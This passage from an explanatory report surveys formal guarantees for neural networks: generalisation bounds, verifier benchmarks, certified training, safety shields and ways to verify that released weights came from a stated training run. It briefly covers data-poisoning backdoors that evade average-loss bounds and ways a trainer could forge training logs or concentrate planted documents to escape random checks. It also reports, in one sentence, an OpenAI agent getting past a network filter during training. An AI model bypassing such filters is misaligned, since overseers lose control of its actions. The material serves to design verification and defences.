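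Qiu and colleagues report about one bit per weight, compared with four for the best earlier bounds. With 20 tokens per weight and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the formula gives a gap of about 0.64 instead of 2.0, apart from the term with Σ. This means the model's probability for the correct token could be lower on new text by an average factor of 1.9 rather than 7.6. The number of bits per weight also fell as the models grew. If this trend continues, the guaranteed gap will approach zero.

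The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher it learned from, so a company would have to deploy the student to benefit. Producing the list of picks would also take an impractical amount of computation. Qiu and colleagues only calculate the list's length, which is enough for the proof because the bound requires only that a short description exist.

A held-out test usually gives stronger assurance with less work than a bound based on description length. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that a held-out bound is the same for a fine-tuned add-on of 1,000 bits and one of a million bits if their held-out errors are equal. The paper presents this as a limitation, because the bound carries no information about the model beyond its score. This can be an advantage for someone who only wants to know how often a model fails, since complexity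 doesn't loosen the bound. Description-length bounds are more useful for explaining why large models do well on new text at all.

These guarantees rule out a model that has merely memorised its training text and does badly on new text from the same source. They leave open nearly everything else about a model's behaviour, because they bound an average over tokens. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted made up such a small share of the training text that learning or ignoring them would hardly change a model's average loss, so the bound would be almost the same with or without the backdoor.

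## Proofs about the finished weights and the software around them

After training, the weights are fixed numbers, and anyone who has them can try to prove properties of the function they define. Such a proof holds regardless of how training produced the weights. Proofs can also cover the ordinary software around a model, which limits what the model's outputs can do, and these proofs may hold for every possible set of weights.

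### What a network property looks like

Most proofs about finished weights show that every input in some set X produces an output in some set Y. A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. A verifier is a program that tries to find a counterexample or to prove that none exists.

The oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a group of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They receive five measurements, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and choose one of five advisories. Engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote the properties. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. X is then a range for each of the five measurements, which is easy to write down.

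Defining X is much harder for camera images, because nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures that show a pedestrian. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain that people usually approximate the inputs a network will meet by small regions around known examples. X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value. If the network gives the same class throughout X, it is robust around that photograph, but this does not cover a photograph of the same pedestrian taken from two steps to the left.

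### Bounds and case splits

A network with one input shows how a verifier works. Let the output be

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2. The simplest method replaces every number with an interval. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This is correct but too wide, since the true range is 0 to 1. If the property requires an output of at least 0, the method can neither prove it nor find a counterexample. As with the poisoning certificates, the cause is that x appears twice.

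Splitting at x = 1 solves the problem if the verifier also tracks each value as a formula in x. For x from 0 to 1, the second ReLU returns 0, so the output is x, which is at most 1. For x from 1 to 2, both ReLUs return their inputs unchanged, so the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. Intervals alone would not be enough even after the split, because for x from 1 to 2 they give an output range of 0 to 2.

Modern verifiers try to avoid splits by bounding ReLUs with straight lines. On this range, ReLU(x − 1) is never above x/2 and never below α(x − 1), for any slope α between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − α(x − 1). With α = 0 this upper bound reaches 2, but with α = 1 it is exactly 1, which gives the true range without a split. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent on a GPU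 and splits cases only when the bounds are too loose.

In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each unit that could be either on or off. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, the bounds determine in advance whether many units are on or off, and a verifier can stop working on a case as soon as its bounds prove the property for that case.

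The difficulty depends on how the weights express a function as well as on the function itself. If z always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) is simply z and needs no split. But

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

also equals z, and both of its units can be on or off. A program called ReluSplitter makes changes of this kind to create harder tests from existing networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the two best tools still solved all 120 problems in that benchmark, which includes some of the original networks. A simple tool that never splits solved 43 percent.

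### Why no method is fast for every network

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for all such networks would therefore give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". To turn this into a question about a network, let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1,

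ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. A second output has to exclude values between 0 and 1. It adds up ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5) for each variable a, which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The conditions can all hold exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

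The competition uses 100 random networks of this type, with up to 100 variables, because their correct answers are known in advance. Four tools solved all of them. As with Rice's theorem, a worst-case result doesn't show that the networks people care about are hard to verify.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. It was a new tool that its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

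The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights in a network | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for collision advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | Bounded errors, or larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes keep the class | 139 | 38 | 23 |
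| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the class | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Small pixel changes keep the class | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, one property could take days. The competition's time limit for each is now under two minutes. VGGNet16, an image classifier from 2014, has the most weights of any network in the competition, but DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 5,000 times as many. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow small changes to all 150,528 input values. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller, but their units jump between −1 and 1, and no tool proved any of their properties.

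Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The benchmark for image transformers uses two networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. Its designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced the usual layer normalisation with an operation that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. X allows a change of 1/255 in each pixel value, and the designers left out images that were too easy or for which an attack had already succeeded. The competition's totals imply that α,β-CROWN proved at least 117 of the remaining 200 properties. Another benchmark includes transformers among image generators with up to 68 million weights, but only five input numbers vary.

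safeNLP is the benchmark closest to language. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units uses 30 numbers per sentence to classify it, for instance as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers produced variants with typos, changed words or different phrasing, and took the smallest box that contains all their numbers. The property to prove is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A new paraphrase may fall outside a proven box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

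### How far to trust a verifier

Verifiers are large programs with bugs of their own. If a tool wrongly claims a proof, the organisers usually notice only when another tool produces a counterexample. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94.

Rounding also causes trouble, because most verifiers reason about exact numbers. In 2026, a tool earned full points for a counterexample that violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but such a counterexample did not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Two tools could therefore earn points for opposite answers.

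A verifier can make its claims easier to check by producing a certificate. Suppose a case requires x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. Adding the last two conditions gives x + y ≥ 2, which contradicts the first, so the case is impossible. The certificate only has to record how much of each condition to add. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes how researchers extended the verifier Marabou to produce such certificates, and how others then wrote a checker and proved it correct. George and colleagues' TorchLean also checks certificates from outside tools. The competition does not yet require certificates, but its organisers name requiring them as a long-term goal.

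### Certified training

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to verify. For x between 0 and 1, both ReLU(x) and ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) equal x. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of 0 to 1 for the first, but a looser range of −2 to 3 for the second. An ordinary loss has the same value for both because their outputs are identical.

Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. For each training image, the program computes intervals for the outputs over all images within the allowed change, then the loss for the worst outputs in those intervals. The ends of the intervals depend on the weights through additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so they have gradients, and gradient descent can move towards weights with tight bounds. This worst-case loss is very pessimistic, so current methods combine it with the loss on the worst image that a search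 can find.

Kaulen used certified training to produce the networks in the next table for a competition benchmark. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the class. The last column gives the share of problems that α,β-CROWN could not settle within 1,000 seconds.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Unsettled (%) |
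|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ordinary training commonly reaches about 95 percent accuracy on it. Accuracy is therefore nearly 40 points lower with a guarantee for changes of 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range, though some of that gap may come from the choice of network. For changes of 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. The lower certified accuracy may partly reflect the verifier's limits, since the verifier left twice as many problems unsettled for the wide network.

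A bug in certified training cannot produce a false certificate, because the verifier examines the final weights afterwards. The situation is different when only the loss function has a proof. Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, used Isabelle to generate a loss function from rules about movement, such as always staying clear of an obstacle. For the rule a ≤ b, the loss is

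γ·log(e^((a−b)/γ) + 1),

where γ controls the amount of smoothing. They proved that as γ approaches 0, the loss on a path approaches 0 exactly when the path obeys the rule. This rules out the kind of mismatch they found in earlier work, where the code for "not equal" differed from the formula in the paper. But training uses a positive γ. With γ = 0.1 and a = b, the loss is 0.07 even though the rule holds. Gradient descent may also stop before the loss is small, and a path that was not in the training data may break the rule. Chevallier and Whyte show by experiment that their network learned to follow the rules, which is evidence about the tested paths and not a proof.

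### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The verifiers above treat a network as a long calculation and use no knowledge of how it solves its task. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested whether such knowledge can shorten a proof. They trained 151 tiny one-layer, attention-only transformers to return the largest of a few whole numbers, and tried to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

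With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input makes the proof 64 times longer. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the model outputs the number that gets the most attention. The proof therefore only has to consider the largest number, the number in the last position and the largest of the remaining competitors, while assuming the worst about everything else. That leaves at most 64³ combinations, about 262,000, however long the input is. The resulting bound was close to the true accuracy.

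Gross and colleagues wrote 102 variants of such proofs and compared each proof's length with the accuracy it guaranteed. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but for a given length, a more faithful explanation of the model gave a better bound. Proof length is therefore a useful test of an explanation, because an explanation that leaves out something important will not support a short proof with a good bound.

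The shortest proofs replace a matrix of weights with a simple pattern plus a remainder that looks like noise. Suppose the remainder leaves 100 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total error is typically about 0.1 in size, but a proof that doesn't track the signs has to allow for a total of 1. These allowances compound when the output of one approximated matrix feeds into another, so the guaranteed accuracy drops quickly even though the model is nearly always right.

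Later studies extended the method to other small tasks. Wilson Wu and colleagues applied it to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof was three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues obtained useful bounds for the non-attention layer of a model that does clock arithmetic. Neither result shows that the method would work for a language model, because both tasks have an exact mathematical answer and few enough inputs to check one by one, and nobody has an explanation of how a language model works.

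### Properties that hold for all weights

A proof about particular weights no longer applies after the next training step, but a guarantee for all weights still does because it comes from the code around them.

The simplest example is a limit on the output. If a program replaces every steering command above 5 degrees with 5 and every command below −5 with −5, we can prove that the command stays in that range whatever the network computes. The proof still depends on its model of arithmetic, because a network can return NaN, the floating-point value for an invalid result, and many libraries' clipping functions pass it on unchanged.

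An architecture can also have a property built in. Consider a unit of the form

e^u · ReLU(e^v · x + c),

where u, v and c are the trained numbers. Since e^u and e^v are always positive, a larger x can never give a smaller output. The same is true of any sum of such units, and of several layers of them. Some networks in the NN4Sys benchmark are supposed to have this property, and a verifier has to prove it again for each set of weights. With the built-in version, no further proof is necessary, but the network can't learn a relationship that falls anywhere, even if the data contain one.

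Large language models also have a guarantee of this kind. When a model predicts the next token, a mask hides all later tokens from the attention layers, so later text cannot influence the prediction, whatever the weights are. Like most properties that people know how to build in, this one restricts where information can flow but guarantees little about the quality of the prediction.

### A shield for a car

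A shield is a program that checks each action a policy outputs and replaces the unsafe ones. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the term to reinforcement learning in 2018. The following example adapts a car-following problem from Komendantskaya's paper.

A car follows another that drives at constant speed. The gap between them is p metres, and the rear car is closing it at v metres per second. It can brake at B = 5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/(2B) metres to match the other car's speed. To keep the example simple, suppose the rear car never drives slower than the one in front. Once a second, the shield does the following:

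1. Measure p and v.
2. Ask the policy for an acceleration.
3. Predict the gap and the closing speed one second later.
4. Allow the proposed acceleration if the predicted gap is larger than the braking distance at the predicted speed.
5. Otherwise, brake at B.

Suppose the gap is 25 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second.

| Proposed acceleration | Gap after 1 s | Closing speed | Braking distance | Decision |
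|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 14 m | 12 m/s | 14.4 m | Brake instead |
| 0 | 15 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | Allow |
| −5 | 17.5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | Allow |

Accelerating for one second would still leave a gap of 14 metres, so a program that checked only for a collision within that second would allow it. But stopping would then take 40 centimetres more than that gap, even with full braking.

The proof is by induction and assumes that the gap is larger than the braking distance at the start. If the shield allows a proposal, it has already checked in the fourth step that the gap will still be larger one second later. If it brakes instead, the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. In the example, the difference is 25 − 10 = 15 metres before braking and 17.5 − 2.5 = 15 metres after it. The gap therefore always stays above the braking distance, which is never negative, so the cars never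 touch. The proof assumes nothing about how the policy chooses its proposals, so it holds for every set of weights, including those from poisoned data or a reward with the wrong sign, even if the policy drives very badly.

Komendantskaya's own version replaces the shield with a proof that the network brakes at B or harder in every state where braking can still prevent a collision. A second proof, about the cars' motion, then shows that they never collide. This approach needs no extra program in the car, but someone has to verify the network again after every change to its weights.

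Few problems have a formula as convenient as the one for braking distance. If the number of states is finite, a program can compute which ones are safe. It starts with the set of all states that are not accidents and removes any state in which every action could lead out of the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. The shield then allows only actions that cannot lead out of the remaining set. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so another approach is to train a network to recognise safe states and then verify the network. The 2026 competition included 12 such problems from control tasks with two to six variables. α,β-CROWN proved six of the learned safe sets correct and found counterexamples to the other six.

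### The environment model

The shield's proof needs a model of the environment. The model above assumes exact measurements, brakes that act immediately and always deliver 5 metres per second squared, and a car in front that never changes speed. If any of these assumptions is false, the proof remains correct but does not apply to the road.

On a wet road, for example, the brakes may deliver only half as much. The shield allows a gap of 15 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, but the car would then need 20 metres and would hit the car in front. The assumption of constant speed is even less realistic. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second, the closing speed is zero and the formula allows any gap. But if the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops within 56 metres while the rear car needs 90, so the gap has to be at least 34 metres. Engineers can put such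 worst cases into the model, but each one makes the shield more restrictive, and with too many the car would hardly be able to join a motorway.

Vehicle control suits this method because a few numbers describe the situation, physics limits how fast they can change, and a collision is simple to define. There is also usually a fallback, such as braking, that works regardless of the policy's output.

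Little of what a shield needs is available for free text. A program can restrict a language model to tokens that keep its output in a fixed format, and one can prove for all weights that every finished output will have that format. But a correctly formatted output can still make a false medical claim. To block harmful text, a shield would need a formal definition of harm and a model of how readers will respond, and it is unclear whether anyone can write such a specification. The shield could fall back on refusing to answer, but refusal is not always safe, for example when someone asks what to do about a poisoning.

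AI agents that use software tools lie between these cases. A shield can compare each request with a list of permitted ones, and a proof can establish that no other request gets through the shield. The proof covers only the channels it models, so it doesn't rule out requests that bypass the shield. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter.

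## Showing that a given model came from the verified code

A theorem about a training procedure, such as VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, covers a given file of weights only if w₀ = A(D₀, r₀), meaning that program A produced those weights from the stated data and random choices. A company can confirm this for itself by keeping good records, but a regulator or customer needs evidence that the company could not easily have faked. They could repeat the whole run, but that takes as much computation as the original training, so researchers have looked for checks that take less.

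### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the trainer save checkpoints (copies of the weights) during the run and record which examples went into each batch. A verifier then picks some segments of the run, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the updates and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The check passes if they differ by no more than a tolerance ε, which allows for rounding differences between machines. Jia and colleagues intended the method for settling who owns a stolen model and for checking training that a company outsources to other people's computers. They argued that forging these records takes at least as much work as training, because it is hard to run gradient descent backwards from the final weights.

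Researchers later found ways to forge the logs that take little computation, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recounts. One weakness is the tolerance, because several different checkpoints may lie within it, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes. Suppose the one-weight trainer has a learning rate of 0.001, every label is 1 and the tolerance is 0.01. An honest update from 0 raises the weight by 0.001. A forger could write a log in which the weight starts at 0 and falls by 0.008 at every update. After 110 updates the weight is −0.88, and every check has passed because each logged weight is less than 0.01 from the value the verifier computes.

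A forger can also misstate the data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing some training examples with others that lead to almost the same updates. In the one-weight trainer, batches with labels 0 and 2 and with labels 1 and 1 have the same average slope, so a forger could train on the first and log the second. A theorem about the weights still holds, because the logged data would have produced the same weights. But the log can't support any claim about which data the trainer used, such as a promise to leave out somebody's records.

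The trainer can make forgery harder by publishing cryptographic hashes, which commit it to particular files. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The trainer publishes hashes of the code, the data, the starting weights and the random seed before the run, and a hash of each checkpoint as it appears. The verifier chooses which segments to repeat only after these hashes are published, so the trainer can't adjust the log to fit the choice. Arranging the hashes in a tree also lets the trainer show that one batch belongs to the committed data without revealing the rest.

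### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is wrong, n random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 percent of the segments are wrong, checking 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. That chance doesn't depend on the length of the run, so sampling avoids nearly all the computation needed to repeat a long one. But if only one segment in 10,000 is wrong, 300 checks have a 3 percent chance of finding it. In a run of 10,000 segments, the verifier would have to repeat 9,500 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding the wrong one.

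This matters because a few examples can change what a model does. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 planted documents to create a backdoor. Suppose a trainer secretly adds that many to a run of 100,000 updates, and the verifier checks 300 single updates at random. If each document goes into a different update, the verifier has a 53 percent chance of noticing. If the trainer packs 25 documents into each of ten updates, the chance falls to 3 percent, although the model may learn the backdoor less well. A trainer could also swap in another model's weights during a single segment. That would usually change the weights more than a normal segment does, so a verifier should check the largest changes as well as random ones.

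Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that some attacks ruin a training run within a few updates, before a random check is likely to find them. They study training shared among strangers' computers, each of which runs some of the model's layers. Trusted nodes compare the numbers passed between layers with a running average and exclude computers whose numbers look abnormal. The method worked for models with up to 4 billion weights. It catches strong attacks more often than weak ones, so it is suited to detecting sabotage but would probably miss a few planted documents.

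### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved the checks into the training run. Their software records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch at every update. It then replays 1 percent of the updates, selected using a pseudorandom number computed from each record. The trainer must commit to the result before learning whether the update will be replayed. Each replay runs immediately on the trainer's own hardware, so nobody has to store a long series of checkpoints. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record would break the chain. A verifier needs only an ordinary processor to check the chain and compare its fingerprints with the released model.

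To fingerprint the weights quickly, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result. With two weights, the fingerprint might be the hash of 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Changing only one weight changes this sum, so a change that keeps the sum the same must alter both, for example by adding 0.8 to w₁ and subtracting 0.6 from w₂. Similarly, if the multiplication reduces each row of a matrix to ten numbers, a change that doesn't affect the fingerprint must alter at least 11 weights in any row it touches, which makes it easier to find by comparing randomly chosen weights.

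The trainer must also commit to the update function. Liu and Sharma require this function to be short, because a trainer could hide undeclared training data in longer code.

The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the system, training the largest model on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. With 1 percent of updates replayed, the system almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in the amounts that earlier studies had found were enough to poison a model. However, the tests spread the changed data evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random checks.

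Because the trainer controls the machine that runs the checks, the guarantee requires part of the software to be impossible to forge, even for someone with full access to it. The security proof assumes a cryptographic method for this, but the fast version relies on obfuscated code, which Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption. The verifier must also allow only one attempt per run and count an aborted run as a failure. Otherwise, a cheater could keep trying until no replay checked a false update. Liu and Sharma say this would take about 100 full training runs on average, but by the formula above, that is true only if a run contains about 460 false updates. With ten false updates, a cheater would escape detection on the first attempt about 90 percent of the time.

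### Why other hardware gives other weights

A verifier who repeats a segment on different hardware will usually get slightly different weights from the same code and data, because the order of floating-point additions depends on the machine. Libraries choose different kernels for different chips, and these kernels divide sums among the available cores differently.

Small differences can grow over a long run, which is one reason to compare segments instead of final weights. The verifier starts each segment from the trainer's own checkpoint, so differences build up only until the next checkpoint. Shorter segments allow a smaller tolerance but require more storage. For a model with 405 billion weights in a 16-bit format, each checkpoint takes about 810 gigabytes, and 100 of them take about 81 terabytes.

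The simplest way to handle these differences is to allow a tolerance, ε. The verifier can repeat some honest segments on several machines and set ε just above the largest difference between the results. But any tolerance also lets a forger deviate somewhat from honest training, as the falling weight in the earlier example showed.

The alternative is to use deterministic kernels, which fix the order of every addition so that the verifier can require an exact match. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that this adds 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the training time of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight GPUs. Most of the added time comes from the backward pass through attention. The slowdown is much larger when several GPUs share a single matrix operation, because the deterministic settings for combining their results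 reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. Fixing the order on one type of GPU doesn't fix it on another, so the verifier generally needs the same chips and library versions as the trainer. A defective chip can still make an honest run fail the check, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that how to tell such faults from cheating is an open problem.

Exact results also allow a check that can find a single wrong update. Two parties each carry out the entire run and compare hashes of their final weights. If these differ, they compare hashes of the weights from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For 100,000 updates, this takes about 17 comparisons, and a referee then repeats only one update to see who was wrong. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that such schemes need only one honest party.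 But they require at least twice the computation, and both parties must have the data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A company that wants to keep its data or weights private can use a zero-knowledge proof of training. The trainer convinces a verifier that a committed model is the result of running a stated algorithm on committed data, and the verifier learns nothing else about the model or the data. The algorithm usually stays public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, because the verifier has to know what the trainer is proving. This kind of proof covers only one run, whereas a proof in Lean can cover every possible input to a program.

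These proofs are quick to verify because checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. Suppose the trainer claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. The verifier can choose a random vector x and test whether

A(Bx) = Cx,

which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If one entry of C is too large by 1, the two sides differ by one entry of x, so the test fails unless that entry happens to be 0. With about 10⁷⁷ possible values for each entry, as in many of these systems, this practically never happens. Real systems use a related test called sumcheck and combine it with commitments, so that the verifier never sees the matrices.

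The test needs exact arithmetic, because floating-point rounding would make the two sides differ even for an honest trainer. Proof systems therefore work with whole numbers modulo a large prime and represent weights in fixed-point form, as multiples of a small unit. With a unit of 1/65,536, for instance, the weight 0.875 becomes 57,344. Functions such as exponentials are awkward to express in this arithmetic, so the prover shows that each input appears with its output in a table computed in advance.

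The resulting proof is about a fixed-point computation, so it covers the released weights if the trainer used the same fixed-point program to produce them. An ordinary GPU run in 16-bit floating point is a slightly different computation, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider that mismatch unacceptable for verifying training. A company can avoid the mismatch by training in fixed point, but this lowers the model's quality somewhat. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its fixed-point approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent.

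The first systems handled only small networks. *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each new proof also confirms the previous one, so the final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, however long the run was. Generating the proof takes 15 minutes per update, or more than three months for 10,000 updates.

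Later systems handled larger models by proving only fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025; later renamed VeriLoRA) covered the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for models with up to 13 billion weights. Akgül and colleagues added a committed list of data sources with their licences, and quotas on how much each source may contribute. These proofs take the original weights as an input, so they don't show how the base model was trained.

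Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model. In their system, the trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. This resembles a Seldonian test with hidden weights. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the proof does not show which program produced the model.

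| System | Weights | What the proof covers | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million | One full training update with 16 images | 15 minutes | Abbaszadeh and colleagues |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | One LoRA update | 122 to 249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not reported | One LoRA update | 17 to 31 seconds | Akgül and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 13 billion | Most of the work of scoring one 512-token text | 41 to 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

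The times come from different hardware and security settings, so they show only rough magnitudes. Xia and colleagues estimate that VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove an update as to perform it. Proving 1,000 updates at 249 seconds each would take nearly three days, which a company might accept for an important fine-tuning run. The same slowdown would rule out proving the pretraining of a frontier model. Much of the time and memory goes to accounting for every intermediate value. For a 7-billion-weight model, the proof of one LoRA update uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

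In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that the final model is close to an optimum instead of proving every update. This is appealing for convex losses. In a deep network, however, many very different weights can have equally low loss, so being near an optimum provides little evidence of which program or data produced them.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to combine zero-knowledge proofs with sampling. The trainer would use deterministic kernels and commit to intermediate results during the run, while independent devices recorded the traffic between machines, so that nobody could invent a log for a run that never happened. The auditor would pick random entries from these results, and the trainer would prove that each followed from the actual 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. They calculate that checking 4,605 random entries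 would miss an error affecting 1 percent of all entries with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If the error affected one entry in 10,000, the same number of checks would find it only 37 percent of the time.

They expect this to add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model and think a working version is about three years away. They list 13 open problems, including proving that backpropagation ran correctly on a network with at least a million weights, which they say has never been done. They presumably mean in the machine's own number formats, since Kaizen had already handled 10 million weights in fixed point. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a more cautious design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes re-execution on isolated computers the first choice and zero-knowledge proofs an alternative if they mature.

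### Honest runs with bad results

Replay repeats the stated program, including its mistakes. If someone had replayed OpenAI's run with the flipped reward, the same code would have produced the same weights and every check would have passed. Replay would also miss most of the silent errors that Plumbline found, unless the verifier used an independent implementation. Provenance therefore complements a proof that the code is correct but can't replace it.

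A trainer could also exploit the random choices in training by running the same program with 20 seeds, keeping the model with the behaviour it wants and presenting a valid record of that run. The seed alone made such a difference in behaviour for three of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. To prevent this, the trainer has to commit to one seed in advance, or the verifier has to supply it.

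The training data are the larger problem. A commitment establishes which files the program read, but not whether they were suitable. A model openly fine-tuned on insecure code would pass every check in this section, as would one trained on the secure answers to the same requests. Reading the committed data would expose the insecure code, but not a trait passed from one model to another through lists of numbers.

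## Whether the wanted behaviour can be stated as a specification

A verifier can replay a training run to confirm that a company trained its model on insecure code, but the replay can't show that this makes the model unacceptable. To exclude such a model by proof, someone has to define unacceptable behaviour formally. The third premise of the argument from short code is that correct training can be stated formally. This works well for gradients, because calculus defines them, but no branch of mathematics defines "does no serious harm".

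A formal proof needs a specification that a program can evaluate, and people disagree about whether anyone could write one for safe behaviour. Optimists think this is possible. Others think people can describe safe behaviour in words, or even in equations, but cannot connect every term to something a program can compute. The most pessimistic think no description will capture what people want. The answer may well differ between requirements, so it helps to look at particular ones before judging safety in general.

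### World model, specification and verifier

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the ambitious case for proof in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*. A system more capable than its testers may find situations they never thought to try, whereas a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares finding a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, and checking a proof to confirming that a needle is a needle, which is much easier. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system design something and prove it safe, and trust only the program that checks the proof.

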